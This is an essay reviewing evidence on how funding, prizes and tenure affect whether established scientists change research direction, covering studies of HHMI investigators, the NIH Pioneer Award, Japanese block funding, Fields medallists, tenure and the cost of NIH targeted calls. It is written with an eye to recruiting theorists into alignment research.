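The investigators' relative lead in top papers grew by only 16%. This figure understates the change after appointment, because the career totals include earlier papers, but most of the final gap already existed when HHMI chose them. The most prolific investigator finished with 144 papers in the top 1%, while the highest count in the much larger group of prize winners was 38, so reweighting the prize winners could not produce a match for that investigator.

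### Money and prestige

Even if the scientists were perfectly matched, the comparison would not separate the effect of freedom from the effects of the other things HHMI provides. Nintil estimates HHMI's support at about $1 million a year. Investigators ended up with 0.82 times as much NIH money as the prize winners, but the difference was far too small to cancel out HHMI's contribution. A laboratory with more staff and better equipment would be expected to publish more, and some of the extra papers would be hits. It could also take on a new subject without dropping an old one, which would lower the overlap between old and new subject terms even if nobody had become bolder.

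Prestige is a less convincing explanation. If it had worked by increasing citations to papers that would have been written anyway, the investigators should have pulled ahead soon after their appointment and had fewer flops. Instead, they pulled ahead only later, and their flops increased with their output. Prestige may still have helped by attracting better students, whose effect would take longer to appear.

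If the HHMI effect comes mostly from large budgets, an alignment funder might get most of the benefit from a generous grant restricted to alignment, but if it comes from freedom, the restriction would remove some of what made the programme work. Theorists would gain less from a large budget than biologists would, so the HHMI results may overstate what similar support would do for cryptographers.

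### The Pioneer Award

The NIH also funds people through its Pioneer Award, which pays $700,000 a year in direct costs, according to NJIT's notice for applicants, *NIH Director’s Pioneer Award (DP1 Clinical Trial Optional)*. Nintil reviews an evaluation of the 35 scientists who won the award between 2004 and 2006. The evaluators compared them with matched R01 holders, HHMI investigators, random sets of R01 grants and the finalists who just missed the award.

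The finalists are the most useful comparison group for the Pioneers, but the Pioneers had slightly more citations before the award, so the judges were not choosing at random among equally strong candidates.

After the award, Pioneers did better than finalists on most measures, and finalists had results similar to those of the matched R01 holders. About half of the Pioneers' papers appeared in the top 1% of journals, compared with 30% of the matched R01 holders' papers. Ninety-four experts rated 1,923 papers for impact and innovation, mostly ones the scientists had chosen as their best. The matched R01 holders' upper-quartile rating was about the same as the Pioneers' lower-quartile rating. The experts rated the HHMI investigators' papers slightly above the Pioneers'.

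This gap between Pioneers and finalists seems larger than the one before the award, which is some evidence that the award helped. But the winners also got much more money, so this is not evidence that freedom helped. An average R01 cost almost half as much as a Pioneer Award, and the Pioneers' advantage in number of papers disappeared once the evaluators allowed for cost. For the same total, the NIH could have funded random R01s that produced about twice as many papers and, in most of the portfolios the evaluators drew, more citations overall. The Pioneers' most-cited papers beat those of the random portfolios, though Nintil found no per-dollar figures for this. A funder might therefore prefer the Pioneers if it wanted a few outstanding papers rather than many solid ones.

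For an earlier report on the award, evaluators interviewed 21 Pioneers. Seven had changed what they planned to research, but most had done the research they proposed. Six thought that their project had failed.

About 80% of the unsuccessful applicants also pursued at least part of the work they had proposed, and 24% pursued all of it, with other grants or without funding. If the winners would have behaved similarly without the award, about one in five of their projects depended on it, and most of the others were larger, faster or more complete because of it. The figures are self-reported, and doing "part" of a project can mean very little. Still, they suggest that people who have already decided on a new direction usually find some way to start.

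The judges also looked for a change of direction when they picked winners. A reviewer wrote that one candidate was outstanding but that the proposal did not "seem to be much of a departure" from existing work. Another candidate had worked in the same area for a long time and already had an R01 application pending. As with the Polymaths, choosing winners this way inflates their rate of changing direction in any comparison.

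### Japan's small, secure budgets

HHMI and the Pioneer Award combine freedom with prestige, large budgets and intense selection. Japan's universities used to offer freedom with little prestige, money or selection. They gave each professorial chair, usually a full professor with one or two junior colleagues, a standard research allowance of around $25,000 a year. This block funding did not depend on a proposal or on past results. The same researchers could also compete for project grants.

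Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, compared papers from competitively funded projects with papers from other projects. They surveyed researchers about a sample of papers published between 2001 and 2006, asked what share of each project's budget came from each funding source, and analysed the answers of 1,399 professors. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, which was true of about 75% of projects.

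Wang and colleagues measured a paper's novelty by the journals in its reference list. For every pair of journals, they divided the number of times that papers cited the two together by the number expected from chance. Suppose that in a year with a million pairs, one journal appears in 10,000 of them and another in 2,000. Chance would put the two together 0.01 × 0.002 × 1,000,000 times, or 20. If they actually appear together five times, the pair scores 0.25 and is unusual. A paper's score is the 10th percentile of its pairs' scores, so a paper with a few surprising combinations counts as novel even if most of its references are ordinary.

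Wang and colleagues found that papers from competitively funded projects were more novel on average, although they had expected project grants to produce more conventional papers. The difference was modest, at 0.35 on the novelty scale, or about a sixth of a standard deviation, and it varied a great deal with the researcher's position.

| Researchers | Novelty of competitively funded papers relative to block-funded ones |
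|---|---|
| All | +0.35 |
| Associate and full professors | +0.60 |
| Assistant professors | −0.34 |
| Men | +0.40 |
| Women | −0.55 |
| Seven leading national universities | +0.89 |
| Other universities | +0.25 |

The contrasts by rank and gender are statistically significant, but women led only 5% of the papers, and the gender result weakened when Wang and colleagues defined competitive funding differently. The contrast between universities could be due to chance. The general pattern held with a second measure of novelty and after adjustment for the project's budget.

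The result for established researchers, the group that matters for alignment recruitment, goes against the simple case for unrestricted funding. Panels may give well-known applicants the benefit of the doubt when they propose something unusual. Wang and colleagues also cite the argument that researchers with several possible funders can bend a grant towards their own interests. If so, senior researchers already have much of the freedom that unrestricted funding is supposed to give them. It would instead free their junior colleagues, who have to convince sceptical reviewers without a reputation to help them.

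Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of receiving competitive funding from the effect of selection. They reasoned that a grant cannot have altered a project that went to plan. Competitively funded papers were more novel by 0.37 among projects that stayed close to the original plan and by 0.41 among those that changed course, a statistically insignificant difference. They concluded that panels select novel ideas and that winning the money does not make researchers more creative. But for assistant professors, the novelty disadvantage of competitive funding was much larger in projects that had changed course, which suggests that competitive grants also constrain them after the award.

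They describe the assumptions behind this test as "perhaps heroic", and one is especially doubtful because researchers who expect a panel to judge them may choose a different project from the start and then carry it out as planned. This would appear in the test as selection, even though the funding system had changed what they did. The test also doesn't show what would happen if Japan gave its professors far more block funding. An allowance of $25,000 a year lets someone choose a topic freely, but it is too small to hire a team to work on it.

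The novelty measure also does not show whether anyone changed field. A researcher who has combined physics with biology for thirty years will score as novel with every paper, while a mathematician who moves into biology will score as ordinary if the resulting paper is conventional biology. Novelty may be correlated with changing field, but Wang and colleagues compared individual papers and did not follow the papers' authors over time.

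Since 2004, Japan has been shifting money from block funding to competitive grants. *Japanese Science Policies and Their Impacts on Scientific Research* (2025), a review, argues that this shift and the concentration of money on selected areas have undermined the country's long-term research. That could be true even though competitively funded papers are more novel on average. Block funding may have paid for the early, unpromising work that later led to a convincing proposal, and a comparison of finished projects would attribute the result to the competitive grant.

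### Finalists who just missed

Comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed works best when the judges' final decisions were partly luck. There is some reason to think they often are. Wang and colleagues cite work on NIH review which found that the gap between fundable and unfundable scores was smaller than reviewers could reliably detect, and a study of four European programmes in which productive applicants whom the panels rejected tended to do better than the winners, both before and after the decision.

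The IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute applied this approach to the New Innovator Award, an NIH programme for early-career scientists. It compared the 115 scientists who won between 2007 and 2009 with 120 early-career applicants who had scored well but did not win. Applicants had to be within ten years of their final degree or medical residency and could not yet have held a substantial NIH grant. Few of them would probably have had an established line of work to leave, so even a large effect on their choice of topic would be weak evidence of what a senior cryptographer would do.

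Some larger programmes for established scientists had no comparable test. Canada's main health research agency spent about a sixth of its annual grant budget on seven-year Foundation Grants, which supported people more than projects. It closed the scheme because awards were unevenly distributed by gender, research area and institution. Nintil found no analysis of whether the grants had improved the science. Little is known about the results of the Wellcome Trust's Investigator Awards in Britain either.

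Another possible comparison group is the NIH's own staff, which includes about 1,200 principal investigators who work in its laboratories with secure salaries and no need to apply for grants. Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li wrote in 2020 that they knew of no evidence comparing this arrangement with grants to outside scientists. Such a comparison would have to address its own selection problem, since critics have long complained that federal pay scales make it hard for the NIH to hire and keep the best people.

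## Research direction after a Fields Medal or tenure

HHMI investigators get a large budget as well as freedom, whereas a Fields Medal or tenure provides mostly freedom. The medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, comes with only about $15,000, and tenure comes with no research money, and neither steers researchers towards a particular topic. If established researchers stay in their fields mainly because they fear the consequences of leaving, we would expect some to leave after winning the medal or getting tenure.

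### Medallists and contenders

Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared 47 Fields medallists with mathematicians of similar standing who never won the medal. They listed 86 contenders, each of whom had won at least one of six other major prizes: the Abel and Wolf prizes, which usually come late in a career, and four prizes that each cover one area, such as algebra or geometry. The main comparison group was the 43 contenders whose work from their years of eligibility for the medal had drawn the most citations per year.

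The Fields Medal is awarded only every four years and only to people under 40, so winning is partly a matter of luck. Someone born early in 1970 could compete until age 40, while someone born late in 1973 had a last chance at 36. Borjas and Doran treated each contender's last year of eligibility as the "medal year" and compared the contender's work before and after it.

In their twenties and thirties, Fields medallists and contenders for the medal both published about 3.4 papers a year. Between the ages of 40 and 59, the contenders published 4.1 a year and the medallists 2.9.

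### The edge of a comfort zone

The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 73 fields of mathematics and related subjects. Some are so closely related that moving between them is a minor change, so Borjas and Doran measured the distance between fields by how often papers in one cite papers in another. Partial differential equations, for example, is close to fluid mechanics and very far from K-theory, a branch of algebra that its papers never cited. Papers on partial differential equations make 92.5% of their references to the 15 closest fields, and the share is similar for most other fields.

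For each mathematician, Borjas and Doran took the two fields with the most papers from the years of eligibility and added the 15 fields most closely related to each, which gave a "comfort zone" of up to 30 fields. They counted a paper as a move only if it fell outside this zone. This test is much stricter than the overlap in subject terms that Azoulay and colleagues used for HHMI investigators, because a small change of technique or material would not count as a move.

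Before the medal year, about 5% of papers in both groups fell outside the zone. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for contenders and 25% for medallists. Borjas and Doran compared each mathematician with their own earlier record and adjusted for age and calendar year. The medal raised the chance that a paper fell outside the zone by 16 percentage points, or by 21 points when they based the zone on one main field instead of two. When they defined the zone by the first three or five years of a career, the increase was 13 to 16 points.

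The contenders' rise from 5% to 10% seems to be due to age. After the same adjustments, their papers were no more likely to fall outside the zone once they had lost their last chance at the medal, even though they no longer had a committee to impress and nearly all of them presumably had tenure.

Medallists also did more applied work. Their chance of publishing in one of eight areas outside pure mathematics, including computer science, biology and economics, rose by 75% relative to the contenders'. The eight areas also include mathematics education and "history and biography", so some of the increase may come from essays such as a medallist's memoir of a former teacher.

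Three medallists made moves too large to be artifacts of how papers are classified. René Thom developed catastrophe theory, David Mumford worked on the mathematics of vision, and Stephen Smale helped to lay the mathematical foundations of chaos theory. Smale astonished a young physicist by saying he was working on oscillators, a subject physicists finish early in their training. Borjas and Doran suggest that Smale's earlier achievements prevented any real loss of prestige. But they date the conversation to soon after a proof that helped him win the medal, so the proof rather than the medal may have made the move safe.

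### Half of the missing papers

The medallists' annual output fell by 24% relative to the contenders', and Borjas and Doran attribute about half of this fall to time spent on unfamiliar subjects. Their calculation has three steps:

1. The medal raised the share of papers in unfamiliar fields by about 15 percentage points. At four papers a year, roughly the rate at the time of the medal, that is 0.15 × 4, or 0.6 extra papers a year in unfamiliar fields.
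2. A paper outside the comfort zone took about 0.2 years longer to appear after the mathematician's previous one.
3. The extra papers therefore used up 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12 years of work in every year. Losing 12% of one's time would reduce output by about 12%, which is half of 24%.

The figure of one half is rough because the 24% leaves out years in which a mathematician published nothing, and medallists had more of those years after the medal. With these years included, medallists' output fell by about 1.4 papers a year relative to the contenders'. Twelve percent of four papers is about 0.5, only about a third of that fall.

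The delay of 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, is also surprisingly short, and far less than the full period of retraining in the worked example of Manso's model. This may be because exceptional mathematicians learn fast. But the delay is the gap between one published paper and the next, so someone who studied biology for three years while still publishing on topology would have only a short delay. The data would also miss a medallist who tried biology but gave up before publishing in it.

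The decline in output came with a decline in citations and in teaching.

| Measure | Change after the medal, relative to contenders |
|---|---|
| Papers a year | −1.4 |
| Chance of publishing anything in a given year | −12 percentage points |
| Citations per paper | −11 |
| Chance of a year in the top 0.5% of mathematicians for citations per paper | −7.5 percentage points |
| Chance of a year of papers that nobody cited | +5 percentage points |
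| New doctoral students a year | −0.13 |

The last two changes are of borderline statistical significance. The medallists had more failures but fewer great successes, which suggests the wealth effect more than bolder research. Citations may undervalue work like Smale's, since a mathematician who opens a small applied field will have few colleagues there to cite it. The fall in student numbers, about one fewer per medallist every eight years, would matter to a funder who hoped a famous recruit would train others.

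### Salary, invitations and luck

Besides giving a mathematician more freedom, the Fields Medal brings job offers, research money and many invitations. Borjas and Doran found one medallist at a public university whose salary rose by $120,000, or 67%, around the time of the award. Cédric Villani, who won in 2010, said, "Every Fields Medal winner knows how much the productivity decreases after the award", and blamed juries, ceremonies and television. Some invitations probably lead to new subjects, because a medallist who agrees to address biologists gets an introduction that other mathematicians would have to seek out.

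Status may matter more than funding. Stanislav Smirnov, a 2010 Fields medallist, said that the prestige of the prize lets winners take on high-risk projects and perhaps end up "doing something very important". An unrestricted grant does not offer the same protection if a project fails. But fame can also discourage researchers from starting in a new field. Borjas and Doran suggest that some medallists feel they have a brand to protect and no longer publish minor results, and a newcomer's first results in any field are likely to be minor.

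With only 47 medallists, a few people could account for most of the change. Suppose everyone publishes at the same rate, eight medallists work entirely outside their comfort zones, and the other 39 behave like contenders, with 10% of their papers outside. The group's average would be 25%, the same as the real one. A better description would then be that about one medallist in six has a second subject in mind and takes it up when the chance comes, not that the medal makes mathematicians more adventurous in general.

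The comparison group may also make the medallists look more likely to change fields than they are. Four of the six prizes used to identify contenders are for work in a single area, while the Fields committee, as Borjas and Doran note, may look for breadth. Mathematicians with broad interests could be more likely to change fields later, even if they had done so no more than others by their mid-thirties. Borjas and Doran checked the fall in output against a second group, mathematicians invited to give plenary lectures at the main mathematics congress, and got similar results, but they report no such check for changes of field. Still, the two groups had changed fields equally rarely before the medal year, and the gap afterwards is several times its margin of error, so the medal probably caused a good part of it.

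The effects of other major prizes are less clear. *Resting on Their Laureates?* (Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) compared 140 winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine with 176 winners of the Lasker Award, a less famous prize for medical research. In the decade before the prize, Nobel winners published about one more paper a year than matched Lasker winners. Ten years after it, they published about one fewer a year. Before the prize, their papers also drew on ideas one to three years newer than those in the Lasker winners' papers, but afterward they drew on older ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues think the most compelling explanation is that public duties take laureates away from research.

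The age of the ideas in a paper does not show how far its author has moved from earlier work, but the results make it doubtful that fame alone makes scientists more inventive. Northwestern University's *Nobel prizewinners have different career patterns than peers* (2020) describes a milder pattern. The average impact of laureates' papers fell by 11.1% in the year after the prize and recovered by the fourth year, while the number of papers did not change. A drop of that length could come from learning a new subject or from spending a year attending ceremonies.

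NBER's *Prizes and Productivity* (2014), a summary of the Fields research, warns against applying the findings to other prizes, because the Fields Medal comes early in a career and mathematicians can work without expensive equipment. A laureate in medicine is usually much older than a Fields medallist and has a laboratory to run, with staff who depend on its grants.

### New topics after tenure

Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025) describes the largest study of what professors do after getting tenure, published in the journal PNAS in 2025 by Giorgio Tripodi, Benjamin Jones, Dashun Wang and coauthors. The researchers matched staff lists from American universities with publication records and followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015. The data cover the five years before and after each professor got tenure.

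Publication rates climbed steeply before tenure. Afterwards, output stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, where people work alone or in small groups. Across the sample, the share of papers among the most cited 5% in their subfield fell after tenure, while the share with unusual combinations of references rose. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, reports Dashun Wang's view that "after tenure, people take more risk", and attributes the lower output in mathematics and economics to people branching out.

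The researchers linked any two of a professor's papers that shared a reference, then used an algorithm to group the linked papers into clusters. They counted a cluster as a new topic if it contained only papers from after tenure. This method detects much smaller moves than leaving a zone of 30 fields, including some within a single specialty. But it misses some of the largest moves, because a single paper that shares no references with the professor's other work belongs to no cluster.

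The timing of these new topics is hard to interpret, because a professor who takes up a new subject every few years will have topics that appear only in the second half of any 11-year period, even if tenure has no effect. The same caution applies to the rise in unusual combinations. In a comparison of each professor's papers before and after tenure, the share that counted as novel rose by 1.6 percentage points after adjusting for subfield, and by 0.7 points among papers in the same journal. These estimates do not adjust for age or calendar year, although a second measure, which ranked papers only against others from the same year and subfield, also rose.

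To separate the effect of tenure from that of career age, the researchers compared people who had taken different numbers of years to reach tenure. The break in publication rates followed the tenure year. About 1,500 professors without tenure, matched by subfield and year of PhD, showed no similar break. The researchers dated tenure from the promotion to associate professor, although Kellogg Insight notes that some institutions grant it at a different point. Personnel records from two large universities confirmed the pattern. Tenure therefore almost certainly changes how much people publish. The evidence that it changes what they work on is weaker, because the comparison groups mainly tested publication rates.

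### Economists who stayed put

*Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, by Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, separates the effect of tenure on choice of topic from that of career age, and finds no effect of tenure. They studied professors who had worked in the top 50 American economics and finance departments. They checked whether each of 16,280 papers was the author's first in one of 12 subject areas, such as labour economics or finance. They adjusted for the author's years in the profession and for the number of areas in which the author had already published, since someone who has tried most of them has few new ones left.

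When each economist is compared only with themselves, tenure raised the chance that a paper was in a new area by 0.9 percentage points, give or take about two points. It also had no clear effect on whether they published in new journals or with new coauthors. These results rule out a large shift within economics but not a shift to other fields, because the data come from 51 economics and finance journals. An economist who took up epidemiology would appear to publish less.

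Brogaard and colleagues also conclude that economists take fewer risks after tenure. The share of their papers in the most cited 10% fell from 20% in the year of tenure to 15% ten years later, and the number in the least cited 10% rose by about a third between the second and tenth years after tenure. But the Fields medallists also had fewer highly cited papers and more uncited ones while they were moving much further from their earlier subjects than before, so citation counts alone cannot show whether tenured economists take fewer risks. The direct check on subject areas is more informative and shows little movement in either direction.

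In *Academic tenure, risk-taking and the diversification of scientific research*, Franzoni and Rossi found that scientists' research interests were more diverse when they had tenure, even after allowing for fixed differences between individuals. They followed 562 scientists over 15 years and used an algorithm to sort the scientists' publications into themes by meaning. They measured diversity with Blau's index, the probability that two papers picked at random, with replacement, belong to different themes. A scientist with one theme scores 0, and one who divides their papers equally between two themes scores 0.5.

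This need not conflict with the result for economists, because the two measures differ. An economist can add a second theme without leaving labour economics. Adding a theme also differs from changing field because work on the old theme can continue. Together, the studies make it likely that job security leads some people to widen their research, mostly into topics close to their existing work. None of them shows that it often leads people to a distant field.

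Five years may be too short to see the larger moves. A professor who begins retraining the year after tenure might publish little in the new subject before the data end. Borjas and Doran, by contrast, could follow many medallists for decades. A newly tenured professor also still needs grants, promotion to full professor and the respect of specialists, all of which a Fields medallist can largely take for granted.

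### From mathematicians to theorists

Among the groups studied before and after gaining more research freedom, mathematicians most resemble the complexity theorists and cryptographers whom alignment funders want. Both groups prove theorems, mostly alone or with a few colleagues, and can change subject without replacing a laboratory or finding new work for a dozen employees. The scientists in the HHMI studies would have to do both. A change of subject in mathematics is also easier to attribute to the professor rather than to new students or postdocs.

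The tenure study groups all of computer science with the laboratory fields, where output stays high after tenure. This could mislead a funder, because a complexity theorist works much more like a mathematician than like someone who runs a robotics group, and would probably publish fewer papers after tenure, as mathematicians do.

The medallists' results are encouraging evidence that theorists can change fields. Some of the best pure mathematicians of the last century moved into distant applied subjects in mid-career, and a few did important work there. The results give less reason to expect moves into any particular field, because nothing about the medal directs anyone to one. A comfort zone of 30 fields leaves 43 outside it. If the 25% of medallists' papers that fell outside were spread evenly, each of those 43 fields would receive about 0.6% of all the medallists' papers, or one in 170.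 Real moves are not spread evenly, and a field with attractive problems would receive more than that.

The contenders may be a better guide than the medallists to what a typical senior theorist would do. They were secure, admired and free to work on almost anything, as are most of the people an alignment funder would approach. They lacked the fame of the medal, which an unrestricted grant would not give them either. About nine in ten of the contenders' later papers were inside the comfort zone.

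## How much targeted money it takes to change a scientist's direction

A funder that can't count on researchers with unrestricted funding to choose its subject can reserve money for that subject and see who applies. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money this takes in American biomedical research, using two kinds of competition that the NIH runs side by side. In the open competition, scientists can propose almost anything within medical research. In a targeted call, the NIH publishes objectives, sets money aside for them and convenes a panel just to review the applications. Scientists who apply to a call have decided that the money is worth the change of direction, and most of those who ignore it have decided that it isn't. With enough calls of different sizes, and scientists whose work is at different distances from them, Myers could use these decisions to estimate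 how much money it takes to get a scientist to move.

### From applications to a price

Myers measured the distance between each call and each scientist's earlier papers by comparing their text, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. Two documents score as similar when both make heavy use of terms that are rare elsewhere. A term's weight in a document rises with the number of times it appears there and with the square root of its rarity. The score multiplies each term's weights in the two documents and adds up the results, so a term 100 times rarer than another has 10 times the weight in each document and adds 100 times as much to the score. A shared mention of simian immunodeficiency virus raises the score of two abstracts far more than a shared mention of "cells", which adds almost nothing.

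Myers then paired potential applicants with calls. Of about 20.2 million pairs, roughly one in 1,800 led to an application. Myers estimated how the chance of applying depended on similarity, the amount of money in the call and the number of rivals the scientist could expect. Rivals matter because more money attracts more applicants, and the added competition discourages scientists from applying, which hides part of money's effect. Expected rivals can't be observed directly, so Myers predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the other factors and added up the predictions for everyone else. In one version of the estimates, allowing for rivals raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%.

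In that version, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's earlier work raised the chance of an application by 17.5 in 10,000. (A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity typically varies.) A pot one standard deviation larger raised it by only 4.1 in 10,000. The pot would therefore have to be about 4.3 standard deviations larger to make up for a call being one standard deviation less similar. In other versions on the same scale, the ratio ranged from about three to nearly six.

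The average scientist would be indifferent between a familiar project and one that was one standard deviation less similar to their past work but offered four times the expected funding. The fourfold figure appears in the appendix to the published article and in the 2018 working paper, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*. The working paper also put the increase at an extra $1 million a year. Myers dropped both numbers from the published abstract, which describes the increase only as "a substantial amount of funding in expectation", and the appendix gives only the fourfold figure. If quadrupling the funding adds $1 million a year, the starting point is about $330,000 a year. That is not far from the $400,000, including overheads, that the average NIH award in the data paid in its first year.

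In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding produces a 1% change in similarity. If the relationship were linear, quadrupling expected funding (300% more) would produce a 30% change.

### From one vaccine to another

A standard deviation is a small move by everyday standards. To show how small, Myers took a biomedicine paper and an economics paper and used the NIH data to work out what sort of project their authors might do next.

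| Last project | Unusually close next project | Average next project | Unusually distant next project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys | Trial of a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys | DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in rhesus monkeys | Method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses |
| Scale and productivity in drug discovery | Why size is an advantage in drug research | Experience and alliances in drug research | Effect of Medicare on drug research |

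The three possible next projects are one standard deviation apart in their similarity to the last project. The fourfold price is for moving from the second column to the third, for example from a dengue vaccine to a vaccine against a different virus, tested in the same animals. Someone recruiting cryptographers would not count any of the projects in the table as a change of field. Even in the most distant projects, the virologist still works in virology and the economist still studies the economics of the drug industry.

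This price can't reliably be multiplied to estimate the cost of a longer move. A theorist who switched to experiments on language models might be ten standard deviations away on a scale like this one, or the scale might stop working, because two papers with no technical vocabulary in common have a similarity score close to zero however far apart their subjects are. Retraining also tends to take one large effort rather than a series of equal steps. But the estimates do show that even small moves are expensive, so large ones are unlikely to be cheap for the average scientist.

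Part of the money needed to change a biomedical scientist's direction goes to equipment, and single laboratory items often cost more than $100,000. Theorists mostly avoid this expense, but they still give up specialised knowledge and the pleasure of working on problems they chose. Myers's method cannot separate these losses from equipment costs.

### What the fourfold figure leaves out

Expected funding is the size of an award multiplied by the chance of getting it, so a funder can raise it without making awards larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists usually have a 20% chance of winning $400,000 a year. A call that offered the same $400,000 with an 80% chance would quadruple the expected amount, from $80,000 to $320,000. The funder would have to accept most applicants, and so give up much of its ability to choose among them. For a young field with few serious applicants,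 that may be better than paying each of them four times as much. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of the working paper, reports that scientists treated one additional competitor as equivalent to losing about $80,000 from the award.

The figure also describes the average scientist, whom a funder rarely needs. A call with ten grants to give can succeed if a few dozen people apply, and they will mostly be those who find it easiest to move. Calls mainly attract scientists whose work is already close to the topic, as the NIH's did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Scientists at the 80th percentile were still very unlikely to apply.

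Some of the price may compensate scientists for taking on dull or difficult subjects rather than for moving far from their own. NIH staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, and Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said one purpose was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". If scientists had neglected a field for good reason, they would want extra money to enter it even if it were close to their own. Requests from Congress should have the opposite effect, because the diseases it asks the NIH to study tend to offer more scientific opportunity. But the NIH usually dilutes these requests. After the Zika outbreak, for example, the request for a Zika vaccine became part of a much broader call about dangerous pathogens.

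A second approach reaches a similar conclusion without the application model. If changing direction took no effort, scientists would apply to any call with better terms than the open competition until the added competition removed the advantage. Yet awards from calls were about 8% larger over their lifetime, and applications to calls were more likely to win. Dinerstein gives a premium of about 65%, which presumably reflects both the better odds and the larger awards. One explanation is that scientists preferred to forgo this premium rather than do the work of moving. But the premium could also reflect a general dislike of calls or their subjects, and Myers acknowledges that this approach cannot distinguish such fixed deterrents from the difficulty of moving to a more distant subject.

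### More papers, and a disputed return home

Although high switching costs make targeted research more expensive, Myers found that the additional cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue it. A call that pays above the usual rate can attract people who would not have applied for an ordinary grant. According to Myers's slides, targeted grants produce at least as many publications as open ones, and Dinerstein puts the increase in publications from winning a targeted grant at 16–24%. The papers were not noticeably better than those from open grants. In the most fully adjusted comparison in the published appendix, winning either type of grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by 7.3%.

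This is a good result for the NIH, which got research on the subjects it asked for with no apparent loss of output. It is less reassuring for a funder who wants a few people to reshape a young field, because paper counts and journal prestige are weak evidence of whether anyone has done so.

Accounts conflict on whether winners stayed with their new subjects. In a summary, Dinerstein writes that many researchers returned to their primary interests once the award ended, and quotes Myers's view that lasting change would probably need "much larger, sustained levels of investments". In slides from 2024, Myers answers "yes" to the question of whether the changes of direction persist, and lists significant changes in trajectory among the effects of winning. The later account deserves more weight, because it comes from Myers and postdates the published article. But the published analysis tracks how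 similar winners' papers were to the call for only five years after the decision, and Dinerstein gives four years as the typical length of these grants. Because papers take time to appear, most of those published in the fifth year would report work that the grant had paid for. The analysis can therefore show that winners published on the new subject, but it provides very little evidence about whether they were still working on it ten years later.

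### Subjects that grow after a prize

People sometimes move into a subject without being paid to. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 prizes, including the Turing and Wolf prizes and many lesser-known ones. Scientists won these prizes about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. The researchers linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They then matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had been growing at the same rate for ten years, by six measures that included papers, citations and the number of newcomers.

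The prizewinning topics pulled ahead in the year after the prize and kept growing faster.

| Measure, ten years after the prize | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | +40% |
| Citations | +33% |
| Scientists continuing to publish on the topic | +55% |
| Scientists publishing on it for the first time | +37% |
| Scientists among the most cited 5% in the discipline | +47% |

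Just over half of the newcomers had already published on something else, and the rest were just starting their careers. The rise in highly cited scientists is the most interesting result for anyone recruiting established researchers. It also complements the evidence that Fields Medal winners tended to leave their subjects, since a prize may make it easier for the winner to leave a topic while also attracting other researchers to it.

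More funding does not seem to be the reason topics grow after a prize. Among 2,853 topics with available NIH funding data, before the prize the prizewinning topics had the same funding as matched topics or slightly less, and their funding did not rise afterwards. Growth was greater after prizes that rewarded recent research, were specific to one discipline or carried prize money. Prize money would be trivial if spread across everyone in a field, so it is more likely a sign of which prizes scientists take seriously.

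Jin and colleagues call their test non-causal, and some of the growth would have come without the prize, because prize committees are experts who try to recognise work with a future. Matching on ten years of past growth cannot capture a breakthrough from last year that every specialist already knows will open up the subject. The larger effect of prizes for recent work fits this explanation as well as the idea that prizes attract people. A new prize for alignment research, with no history and no famous winners, would probably do much less than a Turing Award.

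### When the money stops

Large, sudden increases in funding can also show whether money brings people into a subject and keeps them there. The best-studied example is the NIH's budget, which doubled between 1998 and 2003, growing by almost 15% a year. The increase covered all of medical research, so it tests what happens when money becomes easier to get rather than when a funder promotes one topic.

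In *Double research funding?*, Jaffe describes how universities trained more scientists and expanded and built laboratories as funding grew. The growth stopped in 2003, and inflation eroded the budget each year after that. Jaffe supports more money for science but concluded that the surge had hurt American life scientists. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for gradual increases, which give the supply of people and equipment time to catch up with demand and do less damage when they slow down. The number of American biomedical publications kept rising steadily after 1999, but not much faster than before.

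The damage comes partly from arithmetic. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012) point out in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* that most of an agency's money in any year is already committed to grants from earlier years. Suppose an agency with a budget of $100 million makes four-year grants, so that $75 million is committed and $25 million is available for new ones. If the budget rises by 10%, the money for new grants rises by 40%, to $35 million. If the budget then stays at $110 million, commitments rise to $85 million the next year and the money for new grants falls back to $25 million. A scientist who saw the boom and took a year to prepare an application would find 29% less money for new grants.

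The prospect of continued funding matters more for people changing field than for those already in it, because newcomers need time to retrain. A funder that announced a large one-year programme could easily attract people but have little money left when they were ready to do their best work. Spreading the same sum over several years, or reserving part of it for renewals, would make the offer more credible.

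Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, compared scientists who won their first R01 before the NIH budget doubled with those who won theirs near the end of the doubling, measuring each group against similar scientists who had not yet won one. The later winners published 14% fewer papers in the next five years, and their work was 9% less novel, as measured by new combinations of scientific content. The fall was 1.7 to 3 times as large among the most capable fifth of scientists as among the others. Lerchenmueller argues that strong scientists chose safer projects because an above-average proposal was now good enough to win, and that the fall did not come simply from the NIH funding weaker projects.

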